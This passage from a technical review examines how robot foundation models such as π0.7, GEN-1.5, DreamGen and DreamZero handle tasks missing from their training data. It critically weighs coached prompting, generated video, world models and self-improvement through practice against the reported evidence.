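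The paper shows the coached scores only as bars on a chart, without the number of attempts. The scores measure progress through the task, not complete successes. Loading the air fryer earns one point each for opening it, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in and closing the basket, so a robot that always completes every step except closing the basket scores 75 percent. Across unseen tasks and unseen pairings of task and robot, Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60 to 80 percent, compared with often more than 90 percent on tasks in the data.

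| New task | Help during the attempt | Reported result | Attempts | Related data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load an air fryer | One command | Partly done | Not given | Two episodes with an air fryer basket, and one from another laboratory |
| Load an air fryer | An instruction for each step | Much better, shown on a chart | Not given | The same |
| Empty an air fryer, toast a bagel | An instruction for each step | Shown on a chart | Not given | Similar appliances in human videos and outside datasets |
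| Fold a shirt on an unfamiliar robot | Generated subgoal images | 80% success | Not given | Folding on a smaller robot, other tasks on this one |

Coaching supplies information that the data may lack. If a coach names every move for the child-proof latch, for example, the robot doesn't have to guess the sequence, but it still has to know how to carry out each move. The coached results are therefore evidence that π0.7 can perform familiar kinds of movement on unfamiliar appliances, but much weaker evidence that it can work out which steps an appliance requires. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, made the same distinction in an interview for BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. He said that users can't simply ask for toast, but that the robot tends to do well if they walk it through the steps.

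Ai and colleagues used the coaching instructions to train a second model that gives instructions automatically, so the coach doesn't have to stay. On five new tasks, the robot performed roughly as well with this model as with a live coach. Nobody recorded new arm movements by remote control, but someone did have to teach each task in words.

Wording also made a large difference. Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, told the same interviewer that an early air fryer experiment succeeded 5 percent of the time, and 95 percent after about half an hour spent improving the explanation. This is an anecdote without a count of attempts, but like FOUNDER's success with GenRL's recordings, it suggests that a failure can come from how the task was specified.

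### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

In the laundry test, the model attempted a familiar task on a different robot. Most of the company's folding data came from a small robot with two light arms. The test used a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier industrial machines, with grippers that are poor at precise grasps. The company had recorded other tasks on these arms, such as putting a pouch in a backpack, but no laundry folding.

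With generated subgoal images, the UR5e robot successfully folded a T-shirt in 80 percent of attempts. The shirt started flat on the table. An attempt succeeded only if all three folds were aligned and the finished shirt got the top mark for quality. The paper describes no step-by-step coaching for this task.

Ten experienced operators then tried the same task by remote control. They had an average of 375 hours of practice across the company's robots but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each had three attempts and no warm-up.

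| | Successful folds | Average share of points |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 80% | 85.6% |
| Human operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

The nearly identical success rates are weak evidence that the robot and the human operators perform equally well. The paper doesn't say how many attempts the robot made, and with 24 successes in 30 attempts, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 63 to 90 percent. The human figure is also slightly odd, because it matches neither 24 successes out of 30 (80.0 percent) nor 25 (83.3 percent). The operators were beginners at this task and would probably have improved with practice.

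The way the robot folded is more informative than the tie. On the small robot, operators often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the longer arms better. It had no recordings of folding on the UR5e to copy this from. It may have learned vertical grasps from the UR5e's other tasks and the order of the folds from the small robot. If so, it combined skills from two bodies, which goes beyond the stitching in OGBench, where all the trajectories for a task come from the same body.

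### Recombination or retrieval

After much searching, Physical Intelligence found two episodes with an air fryer in its own data, both from one home. In one, the robot pushes the basket in. The label on the other describes putting the basket on the counter. The company also found data from DROID, an open collection of robot demonstrations. It says these episodes look quite different from what its robot did in the test, and takes the result as a sign that π0.7 combines pieces of behaviour, much as a language model combines pieces of text.

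The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* is more sceptical, citing the DROID clip, in which a robot arm opens the drawer of an air fryer and puts a bottle inside. The supposedly new task is mostly the same, with a sweet potato instead of a bottle. The article compares this to data contamination in language models, where a test question, or one very like it, appears in the training text and a model can answer from memory.

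With this clip, the data contain a key transition, opening the basket, which rules out the hardest of the four senses in which a task can be missing. The data also include closing the basket and picking up food, so the task is missing mainly in the sense that its parts are spread over separate trajectories, with a different robot, object and kitchen. Some parts may also be present without a useful label. Ai and colleagues concede that related skills could appear in their data under other names or as incidental steps in other tasks, and that it is hard to tell which tasks are unseen in so large a dataset.

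They answer that this kind of generalisation is essentially recombination, and that the practical result is much the same either way. If a robot can do a new task from a user's description, nobody has to collect demonstrations for it.

There are good reasons to believe this. A person can easily switch from a bottle to a sweet potato, but the robot must do so with different arms, different cameras and a different basket. Ai and colleagues also kept all autonomous recordings of their generalisation tests out of the training data, so π0.7 didn't learn from earlier models' attempts at the same tests. π0.7 can also depart from the patterns in its data. The recordings include robots taking food from the fridge to the microwave, but the company collected none of the reverse task, so a model that merely repeated the closest recording would move the food the wrong way. π0.7 did much better on the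 reverse task than the earlier models, although it depended on the generated subgoal images.

There are reasons for scepticism beyond the clip. The company chose the tasks, wrote the instructions and scored the attempts. It compared π0.7 mainly with its own earlier models, and its researchers acknowledge that the lack of standard robot benchmarks makes outside validation difficult. The half hour of rewording was also a search for a prompt that worked on the task being tested, and without it the success rate was 5 percent.

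Whether π0.7 recombines skills or retrieves close matches also affects when its owners can rely on it. If it can combine any grasp with any appliance, they can expect it to succeed wherever the parts are familiar. If it needs a close match in the data, success will depend on whether anyone recorded one, which owners can't easily check. Someone deciding whether to collect more data needs to know where the model's knowledge comes from and where it will succeed or fail, but Shi says both are very hard to tell.

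As of October 2026, prompting had not yet replaced demonstrations for paid work. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, published that month, describes the usual process, in which developers record demonstrations, train the model on them, test it, and use its failures to decide what to record next. One customer, Almond, repeated this process for four days to get a robot to smooth the edges of machine parts. Customers' continued use of demonstrations doesn't contradict the April results, because a factory needs far more reliability than 60 to 80 percent.

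Other roboticists doubt the whole approach. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an October *MIT Technology Review* article, today's most advanced systems are highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data. The article says π0.7 "nearly" loaded the sweet potato, which matches the attempt without a coach. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics says it is fundamentally flawed to think that more training data is the answer.

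A close match in the recordings, like the one The Decoder found, is good evidence that a task isn't new. A search that finds no match is only weak evidence that the task is new, especially if it relies on written labels, because it will miss behaviour that nobody labelled. A stronger test would be to remove the air fryer episodes and the DROID clip, retrain the model and repeat the task. If the robot still loaded the air fryer, that data wasn't necessary.

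Researchers could also build a test object with a mechanism that didn't exist when the data were recorded. In a trial a little like this, Ashwin Balakrishna, one of the company's researchers, bought a gear set at random and asked the robot to turn a gear, which it did. But turning is a common movement, and the robot could see what to turn. A lid that opens only when someone pushes it down and slides it sideways would be much closer to the two-worlds problem.

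### One demonstration in place of instructions

A user can also show a robot what to do. In August 2026 the company Generalist AI presented GEN-1.5, which can attempt a task after a single demonstration. The company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* explains that the model keeps the last 30 seconds of observations and actions as context. A user fills 3 to 12 seconds of that context with a recording of the task, made by a person holding a pair of grippers or by the robot itself. The robot then tries the task immediately, with no change to the model's parameters.

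Across ten tasks, the model succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on average. When the engineers instead trained it on five minutes of data per task, about 50 demonstrations, the average rose to 83 percent. This training took only ten parameter updates, whereas earlier robot models could need tens of thousands.

GEN-1.5's tasks are short and simple, such as opening a jar, pulling a zip or taking money out of a wallet. Most consist of one main movement, while π0.7's coached tasks last up to five minutes, so the two models' success rates are not comparable. However, GEN-1.5 can join two short tasks. After separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, the robot did one after the other and supplied the movements in between.

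The user always provides at least one demonstration, so these tests measure how many a task needs. It is also unclear whether the tasks were new to the model. Generalist AI did not deliberately add the ten tasks to the training data, but it also did not consider what the data contained when it chose them. The ten updates changed the parameters by less than 0.15 percent, which the company takes as a sign that the model already had most of the relevant knowledge. It describes such training as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

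The most surprising behaviour came from a model that had trained on five minutes of demonstrations of brushing a block into a bowl. When given a dustpan instead of a brush, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist AI searched the descriptions of 1,891,392 recorded scenes, and the closest activities it found bore little resemblance to this one. This check is more systematic than Physical Intelligence's, but it could miss actions that the descriptions leave out, such as someone scooping up a toy with a dustpan in a recording labelled "tidy the room".

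GEN-1.5 also accepts demonstrations from a simulator, although its training data contain no simulated experience. According to Generalist AI, a reinforcement learning agent can provide these demonstrations. This suggests a use for exploration that the earlier experiments did not test. An arm like the one in CEE-US could discover a behaviour through simulated play, and a single recording of it might be enough to prompt a real robot, provided the robot had already learned the basic movements.

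### Variety against quantity

If π0.7 succeeds at new tasks by combining parts of recorded ones, adding different kinds of parts to the dataset should help more than adding further examples of the same parts. Ai and colleagues tested this by training two versions of π0.7, one without the 20 percent of the robot data that had the most varied tasks and one without a random 20 percent. Both versions learned from the same amount of data, but the one without the varied data did much worse on new short tasks.

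This result is the paper's best evidence that variety itself matters, but it has another possible explanation. Suppose ten episodes in the dataset closely resemble a test task, and all ten are in the most varied part. Removing a random fifth of the data leaves about eight of them, while removing the varied part leaves none. The result could therefore come from losing a few close matches rather than from losing a general ability that variety provides. Collecting varied data would help under either explanation, but they differ on whether the robot could also do tasks that have no close match in the data.

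Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, argue that robot developers should recruit many independent contributors instead of collecting more from a few teams. They suppose that each contributor has a probability q of recording a given situation. After K contributors, the probability that nobody has recorded it is

(1 − q)ᴷ

With 50 contributors, if one in ten would record a given situation, the chance that it is missing from the data is 0.5 percent. The chance rises to 61 percent if one in a hundred would record it, and to 95 percent if one in a thousand would. Covering rare situations therefore takes a very large number of contributors.

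The formula supports recruiting more contributors, but it doesn't compare this with collecting more recordings from the same people. Felix and Yanase argue that those recordings would mostly repeat familiar situations, but they don't show this mathematically. The formula also concerns how many situations remain unseen, not how well a robot handles them. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 percent of seen situations and 30 percent of unseen ones. If new data reduce the unseen share from half to a fifth, its overall success rate rises from 60 to 78 percent, even though it still succeeds in only 30 percent of unseen situations.

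Their main hypothesis is that, for a fixed number of recordings, success in unseen situations will rise with the number of different contributors, places and objects. They plan to test this on a robot that their start-up is developing, but report no experiments yet. In support, they cite a study of robot manipulation in which generalisation followed a power law in the variety of environments and objects. That finding is more relevant to a familiar task in a new kitchen than to a task that nobody has recorded.

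Varied data can also come from videos of people doing tasks without a robot. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August that it had trained DYNA-2 on over a million hours of first-person human video. Such videos show far more tasks than anyone has demonstrated on robots, but like the motion capture data used to train Meta Motivo, they contain no robot commands.

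## DreamGen: generated video as a source of behaviours the robot never performed

In *DreamGen*, Jang, Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used a video model to generate clips of their own robot doing new tasks. Because video doesn't include the robot's commands, they inferred these from the clips, then trained a policy on both. The real data for the robot, a Fourier GR1 humanoid, covered only picking things up and putting them down. After training on the generated clips, the robot could also water flowers and press a key on a keyboard.

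### From a photograph to a policy

DreamGen first fine-tunes WAN2.1, a video model pretrained on internet video, on 2,884 pick-and-place trajectories so that it learns how the GR1 robot looks and moves. People recorded these trajectories in a single laboratory by controlling the robot remotely. The fine-tuning adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so that the model forgets less of what it learned from internet video.

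They then photographed a starting scene and wrote an instruction, such as watering a plant. The model generated a video that began with the photograph and showed the robot carrying out the instruction. The researchers generated 50 videos for each new behaviour and moved the object between photographs.

DreamGen inferred the actions in its generated videos with an inverse dynamics model, which takes two frames and predicts the actions that led from one to the other. The model learned to do this from the pick-and-place recordings, where the actions were known. If it predicts 16 actions at a time, for example, it predicts the actions between frames 0 and 16, then those between frames 1 and 17, and so on. This gives every frame a short sequence of actions for a policy to copy.

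Finally, DreamGen trained GR00T N1, a vision-language-action model, by behaviour cloning on the generated frames and inferred actions. This stage used no real trajectories of the new behaviours.

The inverse dynamics model was not trained on pouring either. But it only has to identify how the arm moved, and tilting a bottle probably resembles wrist movements in some pick-and-place trajectories. Its training data must therefore cover the robot's movements but need not cover its tasks. This suggests that exploration data could be useful even if they contain little information about objects, since recordings of an arm waving through empty space still show which commands produce which movements. Jang and colleagues did not test this.

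DreamGen also tested a second way of labelling video, which needs no recorded commands. An encoder compares a frame with the one a second later and compresses the difference into a short code, called a latent action. A decoder rebuilds the later frame from the earlier one and the code, so the code must describe what changed. This model can learn from human video as well as robot video. But a latent action is not a motor command, so a policy trained on latent actions also needs some real commands. In simulation, the two kinds of label helped about equally when the researchers added the generated data to real demonstrations.

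### Scores on the new behaviours

In the familiar laboratory, a policy trained on the real pick-and-place data averaged 11.2 percent on 14 new behaviours, while one trained on generated data averaged 43.2 percent. The researchers also tested both policies on 13 tasks across ten unfamiliar places, six involving kinds of pick-and-place and seven involving new behaviours. The pick-and-place policy scored zero on every task, and the policy trained on generated data averaged 28.5 percent. The researchers had not taken the robot to those places to collect data and had only photographed the starting scenes. The paper counts 22 new behaviours, but its task lists contain 21, with watering flowers in both.

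Jang and colleagues call these figures success rates, but they include partial credit. For example, picking up the bottle earns half the points for pouring, which explains most of the pick-and-place policy's 11.2 percent. Each task was attempted ten times, so we can calculate the minimum number of complete successes consistent with each score.

| New behaviour | Real pick-and-place data | Generated data | Fewest complete successes in ten |
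|---|---|---|---|
| Water flowers | 50% | 95% | 9 |
| Hit a keyboard | 0% | 90% | 8 |
| Grab a button | 45% | 75% | 5 |
| Pour water | 40% | 55% | 1 |
| Open a laptop | 0% | 45% | 0 |
| Open a microwave | 0% | 23% | 0 |

Only six of the 14 scores are high enough to show that the robot completed the task at least once. Its 23 percent on the microwave task could have come from grasping the handle in seven attempts without ever moving the door. The scoring criteria for that task also describe closing the microwave, which needs only a push, although the results describe the task as opening it. The experiment is good evidence that generated video can teach some new behaviours, but it doesn't show that the robot learned to open a door.

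Generated data were also less useful than real demonstrations. On four tasks that people had demonstrated, including hammering and folding, GR00T N1 scored 37 percent with 10 to 25 real trajectories per task. Adding 300 generated trajectories per task raised this to 46 percent, while training on 100 real ones gave 69 percent. Generation also takes a lot of computing. One set of 240,000 simulated-kitchen trajectories took 54 hours on 1,500 GPUs, or about 20 GPU-minutes each.

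### Where the new behaviour comes from

The GR1's data contained no examples of watering a flower, but the video model's data included many internet videos of people doing it. Adapting the model to the robot combined the GR1's body with what the model had learned about watering, much as RT-2 combined web knowledge of a face with a demonstrated movement. DreamGen went further than RT-2 because the knowledge it drew from the web included how to move the object.

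Jang and colleagues didn't trace any behaviour to particular videos, so this explanation is an inference, though a strong one. Before adaptation, WAN2.1 almost never produced a video of the robot following an instruction. The researchers had their automated grader fail any video that showed human hands, which suggests that unadapted models often generated videos of a person doing the task.

*World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment. The model was trained on 45 tasks with recorded actions, then tested on five others. It failed almost entirely at some of these, including hitting a block with a hammer, and extra video of the original 45 tasks did not fix this. The model learned to hit the block when its training also included video of the five new tasks, without their actions. Nothing else had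 changed, so the missing information must have come from that video.

The two-worlds argument therefore still applies to internet video. Such video enlarges the dataset and supplies knowledge that links one object to another. If nobody has filmed a mechanism and its appearance doesn't show how it works, a video model can only generate a plausible guess. For the cabinet with four identical-looking doors, it might show a sliding door swinging open.

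### Success in the video, failure in the simulator

A generated video can also be wrong about familiar objects. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded-Dreamer*, show a video that ends in success even though the gripper is in the wrong place. When they replayed the inferred actions in a physics simulator, the robot failed. They describe two common faults. The video may bend the arm into a position its joints can't reach, or the gripper may seem to touch an object that is actually at a different distance from the camera.

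*Physical AI* points out that DreamGen had no such check on each trajectory. Jang and colleagues used a separate set of prompts to measure how often adapted models followed instructions. For new behaviours, human judges accepted 70 to 75 percent of WAN2.1's videos, so a policy trained on unfiltered output would probably copy many failures.

Jiang and colleagues rebuild each scene in a simulator, replay every generated trajectory there and keep those that complete the task. Across seven real tasks, π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, succeeded in 55 percent of attempts on average after training on the filtered trajectories, compared with 64 percent after training on 50 human demonstrations per task. In altered conditions, it succeeded in 49 percent of attempts with the filtered data and 16 percent with the demonstrations. However, their video model had already trained on 100 to 150 scripted, simulated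 trajectories of each task. The method replaces human demonstrators but still requires someone to be able to simulate the task, so the results provide little evidence about behaviours that are missing altogether.

### Forces that a camera can't see

Even a physically correct video doesn't show how hard the robot presses. In *Dreaming the Sound of Contact*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) extracted gripper paths from generated videos and had a real arm follow them. In whiteboard wiping, the eraser passed a few millimetres above the surface, and all ten attempts failed. In carrot peeling, half the attempts failed because the peeler struck the carrot or the arm holding it. Across four tasks, the arm succeeded in 8 of 40 attempts.

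The arm's controller behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, so the arm presses with about 2 newtons for each millimetre that the intended path lies below the surface. In a video, a path 3 millimetres too high, which never touches the board, would look almost the same as one 10 millimetres too low, which reaches the arm's 20-newton safety limit.

The same paths succeeded in 36 of 40 attempts when a regulator adjusted them until the measured force matched a target. The targets came from the loudness of the contact sounds that the video model generated with the video. Regulating the force at all probably mattered more than the sound, since the robot wiped the board in eight of ten attempts with a constant target of 10 newtons and in all ten with the sound-based targets.

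In *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026) trained a simple readout to estimate measured force from the internal features of each of 13 image, video and robot models. Most models' features indicated when contact occurred, but not how strong it was. Features from the best model, V-JEPA 2.1, explained at most 17 percent of the variation in contact force. Further training on robot data did not reliably help, but training on force measurements improved how well that model tracked changes in force. A fridge door and a cabinet door can follow the same path but need quite different pulls, so more video alone may not teach a robot how hard to pull.

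### Errors in the inferred actions

When a robot fails after learning from generated video, the cause may be the video or the actions inferred from it. In *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes. They trained an inverse dynamics model on 9,637 hours of robot data that excluded the test tasks, then applied it to both real recordings and generated videos of those tasks. A simulated arm carried out the inferred actions.

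| Source of the arm's actions | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| Recorded actions, replayed | 72.3% |
| Inferred from recorded video | 57.0% |
| Inferred from WAN2.2's generated video | 0.3% |
| Inferred from WAN2.2's video after extra training | 47.0% |

Inference alone reduced success by about 15 percentage points. The drop was largest on long tasks, from 57.8 to 29.2 percent, probably because small errors accumulate.

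Inferred actions can fail badly if the inverse dynamics model uses unsuitable coordinates. Another version of the model predicted positions in each robot's own coordinates, in which the same movement to the right may count as forward in one laboratory and sideways in another. It fitted its training data better than the main version, which describes movement in the camera's coordinates. But it had memorised the coordinate systems of its training environments and never succeeded on unseen tasks, while the main version succeeded 29.2 percent of the time. The main version also needed a lot of data. With only 500 hours, its average success rate on recorded video was 1.7 percent instead of 57.0.

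Errors in the generated videos reduced success far more than errors in inferring actions from them. The grippers looked flat and their fingers were in impossible positions, while much of the video model's capacity went into the background. In the extra training, Zhao and colleagues penalised the video model whenever the actions inferred from its frames differed from the correct ones. Success then rose almost to the level for recorded video, so the model could draw the gripper accurately enough once its training rewarded that detail.

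These near-zero scores are compatible with DreamGen's 43.2 percent. Zhao and colleagues executed the actions from one video at a time and gave no partial credit. DreamGen's policy learned from 50 videos per task and responded to live camera images, so it could probably tolerate errors in some of the videos. Jang and colleagues also concluded from replaying inferred actions in simulation that video quality was the main bottleneck.

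### Predicting video and actions together

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, February 2026) introduced DreamZero, NVIDIA's next system after DreamGen. DreamZero is a video model with 14 billion parameters that predicts the next 1.6 seconds of video and the matching actions together, instead of generating a separate dataset. After the robot acts, real camera images replace the predicted ones, so errors in the video don't build up. Its training data came from about 500 hours of people operating a two-armed robot in 22 places.

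On ten tasks absent from those data, such as untying shoelaces and ironing, DreamZero completed 39.5 percent of the steps on average, compared with 16.3 percent for the best vision-language-action model. The other models often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction. A separate version, trained on the DROID recordings of a single arm, attempted 20 tasks whose verbs do not occur in those recordings. It made 49 percent progress but finished only 9 of 40 attempts (22.5 percent), compared with five for the best other model. This gap between progress and completion is another reason to read DreamGen's partial-credit scores cautiously.

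Ye and colleagues added 12 minutes of video, without actions, of people doing nine of the tasks missing from DreamZero's data, and average progress rose from 38.3 to 54.3 percent. Twenty minutes of video from a different robot raised it to 55.4 percent. The standard errors are 8 to 10 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. After this training, the model's data includes the tasks, but only as video without actions.

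Varied training data also helped DreamZero, which made 50 percent progress on simple pick-and-place tasks after 500 hours of varied recordings, compared with 33 percent after 500 hours of repeated demonstrations. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model learns inverse dynamics better from such data because they show more combinations of movement and situation. They attribute most of the remaining failures to errors in the predicted video, which the robot follows closely.

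*Vid2WAM* (2026) extended DreamGen's idea of learning from a video model's output to new tasks on a real robot. The robot learned to pull a tissue from its box and to lift out a transparent test tube without real demonstrations of either task.

### Video models that choose among actions

Other systems use video to judge possible actions rather than to generate demonstrations. Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then from under 62 hours of robot recordings with no task labels. It predicts a compressed description of the next image for each possible action, and the robot takes the action whose prediction is closest to a goal image.

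In two laboratories absent from its data, the robot picked up and placed a cup in 80 percent of attempts and a box in 65 percent. Octo, a vision-language-action model, succeeded in 15 and 10 percent. The robot recordings already contained pick-and-place movements, and the researchers supplied images of the intermediate steps, so the experiment did not test behaviours absent from the robot data.

The same limit applies to the experiments in *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2026). The paper's world model learns one set of latent actions from videos of people and two kinds of robot, so that the same latent action moves either a human hand or a gripper up and to the right. During training, a second network must recover the recorded motion from each latent action, which discourages latent actions that only encode what the picture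 looks like.

They then adapted the model to a new simulated robot with a dexterous hand and used it to choose among 500 action sequences proposed by an existing policy. With unseen objects, the robot succeeded in 22 percent of attempts, compared with 15 percent for a world model that encoded each body's actions separately and 17 percent for the average of the policy's proposals. Training on more kinds of body improved the adapted model but worsened the one with separate encodings. But the adapted model could only choose movements that the policy proposed, and each test also required a demonstration to provide goal images.

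*World Action Planner* (2026) returns to exploration data. A vision-language model proposes rough movements, a world model predicts their results, and a planner uses those predictions to improve the movements. For two simulated tasks with no demonstrations, the world model learned from 50 exploratory trajectories that the vision-language model collected in the test environment. On a real arm, the world model learned from ten failed attempts to put a can in a basket. It then predicted that the can would hit the rim, and the planner raised the gripper high enough for the can to clear the rim.

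The explorer was given the task and ready-made commands for closing and opening the gripper, so its data are more like clumsy attempts at a specific task than recordings of a curious agent. Still, the robot learned enough from the ten attempts to place the can, even though none of them succeeded.

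## Self-improving robot models: practice after offline training

The arm learned to clear the basket's rim after ten attempts at the task itself, which offline training does not allow. The limit described by the two-worlds argument is much weaker for a robot that can make such attempts.

A robot practises by repeating a chosen task and training on the results. Unlike a curiosity-driven arm such as CEE-US, which seeks out whatever its models predict badly, a practising robot keeps attempting the chosen task, but it needs a way to tell whether an attempt is going well.

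### A reward from the number of steps left

In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) derived this reward from demonstrations. They trained PaLI, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, on the demonstrations both to copy the recorded actions and to predict how many steps remained before the demonstrator reached the goal.

During practice, a frozen copy of the model makes this prediction before and after each action. The reward is the difference:

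r = d(before) − d(after)

Here d is the predicted number of steps left. Suppose an arm pushes a block towards a target. The first two pushes bring the block closer, and the third sends it sliding past. The last column adds up the rewards from each push onwards, with each later reward weighted 10 percent less than the one before.

| Push | Steps left before | Steps left after | Reward | Total from here on |
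|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 2 | −3.58 |
| 2 | 18 | 17 | 1 | −6.20 |
| 3 | 17 | 25 | −8 | −8.00 |

Training makes actions with a positive total more likely and those with a negative total less likely. The first push gets a negative total here because of what followed, but a good first push will usually average a positive total over many attempts. An attempt counts as successful when the predicted number of remaining steps falls almost to zero, so nobody has to label it.

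FOUNDER's temporal distance is based on a similar idea. However, these robots practised by pushing real blocks, while FOUNDER's policies practised only inside a world model, where nothing corrects a wrong prediction.

The reward is based on the demonstrators' pace, but the robot can become faster than they were. In a toy navigation task, the recorded trajectories passed through five unnecessary waypoints on the way to the goal. The policy trained to copy them reproduced the detours, but after practice it took a nearly direct route.

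### Practice against more demonstrations

Most of the experiments used LanguageTable, in which an arm slides coloured blocks around a flat board, following instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". In simulation, a policy trained on a tenth of the available demonstrations succeeded 45 percent of the time. Training on eight times as many demonstrations raised this to 60 percent. Practice raised it from 45 to 75 percent in roughly 850 episodes, a tenth of the robot time already spent on demonstrations.

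Real robots trained only to copy demonstrations succeeded in about 62 to 63 percent of attempts, whether they learned from 20 or 80 percent of the demonstrations. Practice raised both figures to about 87 or 88 percent. The practice took about 20 hours on three or four robots and increased the number of episodes of this kind in the full dataset by about 3 percent. Collecting demonstrations takes one operator per robot, but one person supervised all the robots during practice, putting back fallen blocks and shuffling any board that had gone about five minutes without a reset.

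This is strong evidence that practice corrects errors that further copying leaves in place.

Practice needed more outside help on a harder task, in which two simulated arms had to fit a peg into a socket. With 5,000 demonstrations and 2,500 practice episodes, the policy did better than one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. But the cameras couldn't show whether the peg was all the way in, so the researchers added a bonus from the simulator when it was. They built a real version of the task but did not complete the practice experiment.

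Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that success could fall if practice continued after success had peaked, which they describe as over-optimisation of the reward.

### From blocks to a banana

To test whether practice could teach a new skill, the researchers replaced the blocks with an artificial banana and had the robots push it to different parts of the board. The robot demonstrations contained no bananas. Within about eight hours of practice on two robots, success rose from 63 to 85 percent.

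A banana pushed in the wrong place spins instead of moving forward. Through practice, the robots learned to push it at its middle or its tips, which they could not have learned from the recorded demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe this as acquiring skills that go far beyond those demonstrations.

The new task was fairly close to the training tasks, though. The arm moved in the same two dimensions on the same board, and the demonstrations included pushing blocks to named places. The policy had also already practised with blocks, and it moved the banana successfully in almost two-thirds of attempts before any banana practice. No key transition was missing from the data. The robots adapted an existing skill to an object with different mechanics, which is useful but a much smaller achievement than learning to open a door without having seen one move.

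The reward also had to generalise, since the model had never estimated the steps left in a task with a banana. PaLI's training on web images and text probably helped. In simulated block pushing, a reward model without such training brought little improvement when there were few demonstrations. One built from separately trained vision and language models did better, but not as well as PaLI.

Estimating progress could be the weak point for the cabinet door that GenRL's arm never opened, as it was for FOUNDER's temporal distance. If the model wrongly scores a slightly open door as a step backwards, practice will teach the robot to close the door.

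### Old recordings during new practice

Existing exploration data can also shorten practice. Zhao, Scannell and colleagues trained a world model on 60,000 simulated trajectories without rewards, from six bodies (*Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data*, 2025). The agent then practised each of 72 tasks with camera images as input and a reward from the simulator.

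Simply continuing to train the world model during practice worked for the walker's running task but failed on hard manipulation tasks, such as placing an object on a shelf. The policy's first attempts rarely get near the shelf, so the new data cover a small region unlike the useful parts of the old recordings. The model then forgets what it learned from those parts. The policy also trains on imagined sequences that start from newly visited states, so few of them come near the shelf.

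The researchers' system, NCRL, addresses this with two methods. One, experience rehearsal, retrieves the old trajectories whose first images are most similar to the first image of the new task. The world model keeps training on these trajectories alongside the new data, and imagined sequences can also start from their states. The old trajectories don't need reward labels for this.

Execution guidance trains a second policy, the guide, to copy the retrieved trajectories. In some episodes, mostly early in training, the guide controls the robot for a randomly chosen stretch, and the learning policy controls the rest. On the five-step latch, random moves succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. If the guide reliably completed the first three steps, the learning policy would need to complete only the last two, which random moves do once in 16 attempts.

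The next table compares NCRL with DreamerV3 and DrQ-v2, two methods that train from scratch. The first three score columns show results after 150,000 steps of practice. The last column shows the higher of those two methods' scores after 500,000 steps on movement tasks and a million on manipulation tasks. Movement scores are out of roughly 1,000, and manipulation scores are success rates.

| Tasks | DreamerV3 | DrQ-v2 | NCRL | Best from nothing, longer practice |
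|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 movement tasks, average | 321 | 226 | 618 | 542 |
| Walker: run | 224 | 143 | 708 | 617 |
| Cheetah: run | 621 | 251 | 544 | 844 |
| 50 manipulation tasks, average | 36% | 43% | 75% | 75% |
| Place an object on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 80% | 43% |
| Disassemble | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The movement recordings are exploration data, collected by curious agents with no task. They made practice much more efficient on average, but the running cheetah did better under DreamerV3 with no recordings. In ExORL, the agents that collected the data spent too little time at high speed to teach the cheetah to run well, and the same lack of high-speed data may explain this result.

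The manipulation recordings came from agents trained on the same 50 tasks, with noise added to their actions. The recordings included failures and partial successes, but the tasks were present in the data. NCRL's success with the shelf therefore shows that practice can recover a skill from poor recordings, not that it can discover a skill absent from them.

The reason rehearsal helps is less clear. Zhao and colleagues report that NCRL maintained its performance on three hard manipulation tasks even when they replaced the retrieved trajectories with unrelated ones. Retrieving close matches may therefore matter less than their explanation suggests.

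Old data can help an agent find its first reward in another way. *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ExPLORe, a method that labels each old transition with its expected reward plus a bonus for novelty. A recorded corner of a maze that the agent has not yet visited during practice gets a large bonus, so the agent goes there. If it finds nothing, the bonus shrinks and the agent tries another recorded place. Ordinary curiosity bonuses reward the agent for reaching the edge of what it has just explored, while ExPLORe can direct it well beyond that edge. NCRL later outperformed ExPLORe on the harder tasks in a comparison by Zhao and colleagues, although they had to modify ExPLORe to get reasonable results on their data.

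### Practice by deployed robots

By 2026, companies and laboratories were using practice to improve robot models of the same general type as π0.7. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy across 16 two-armed robots that restocked shelves, made tea and juice, mixed cocktails and packed shoes. They measured the effect of better offline learning separately from that of practice. Copying demonstrations gave an average score of 0.76. Offline reinforcement learning, which also used failed attempts and recordings of people deliberately exploring failures, gave 0.88. Four hours of practice, or about 60 robot-hours, raised the score to 0.95.

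The gain from practice was largest on the four tasks that took several minutes, where the score rose from 0.79 to 0.91. These scores give partial credit for completed steps. People also took over when a robot needed correcting, and their actions became part of the training data, so not all of the improvement came from the robots' own practice.

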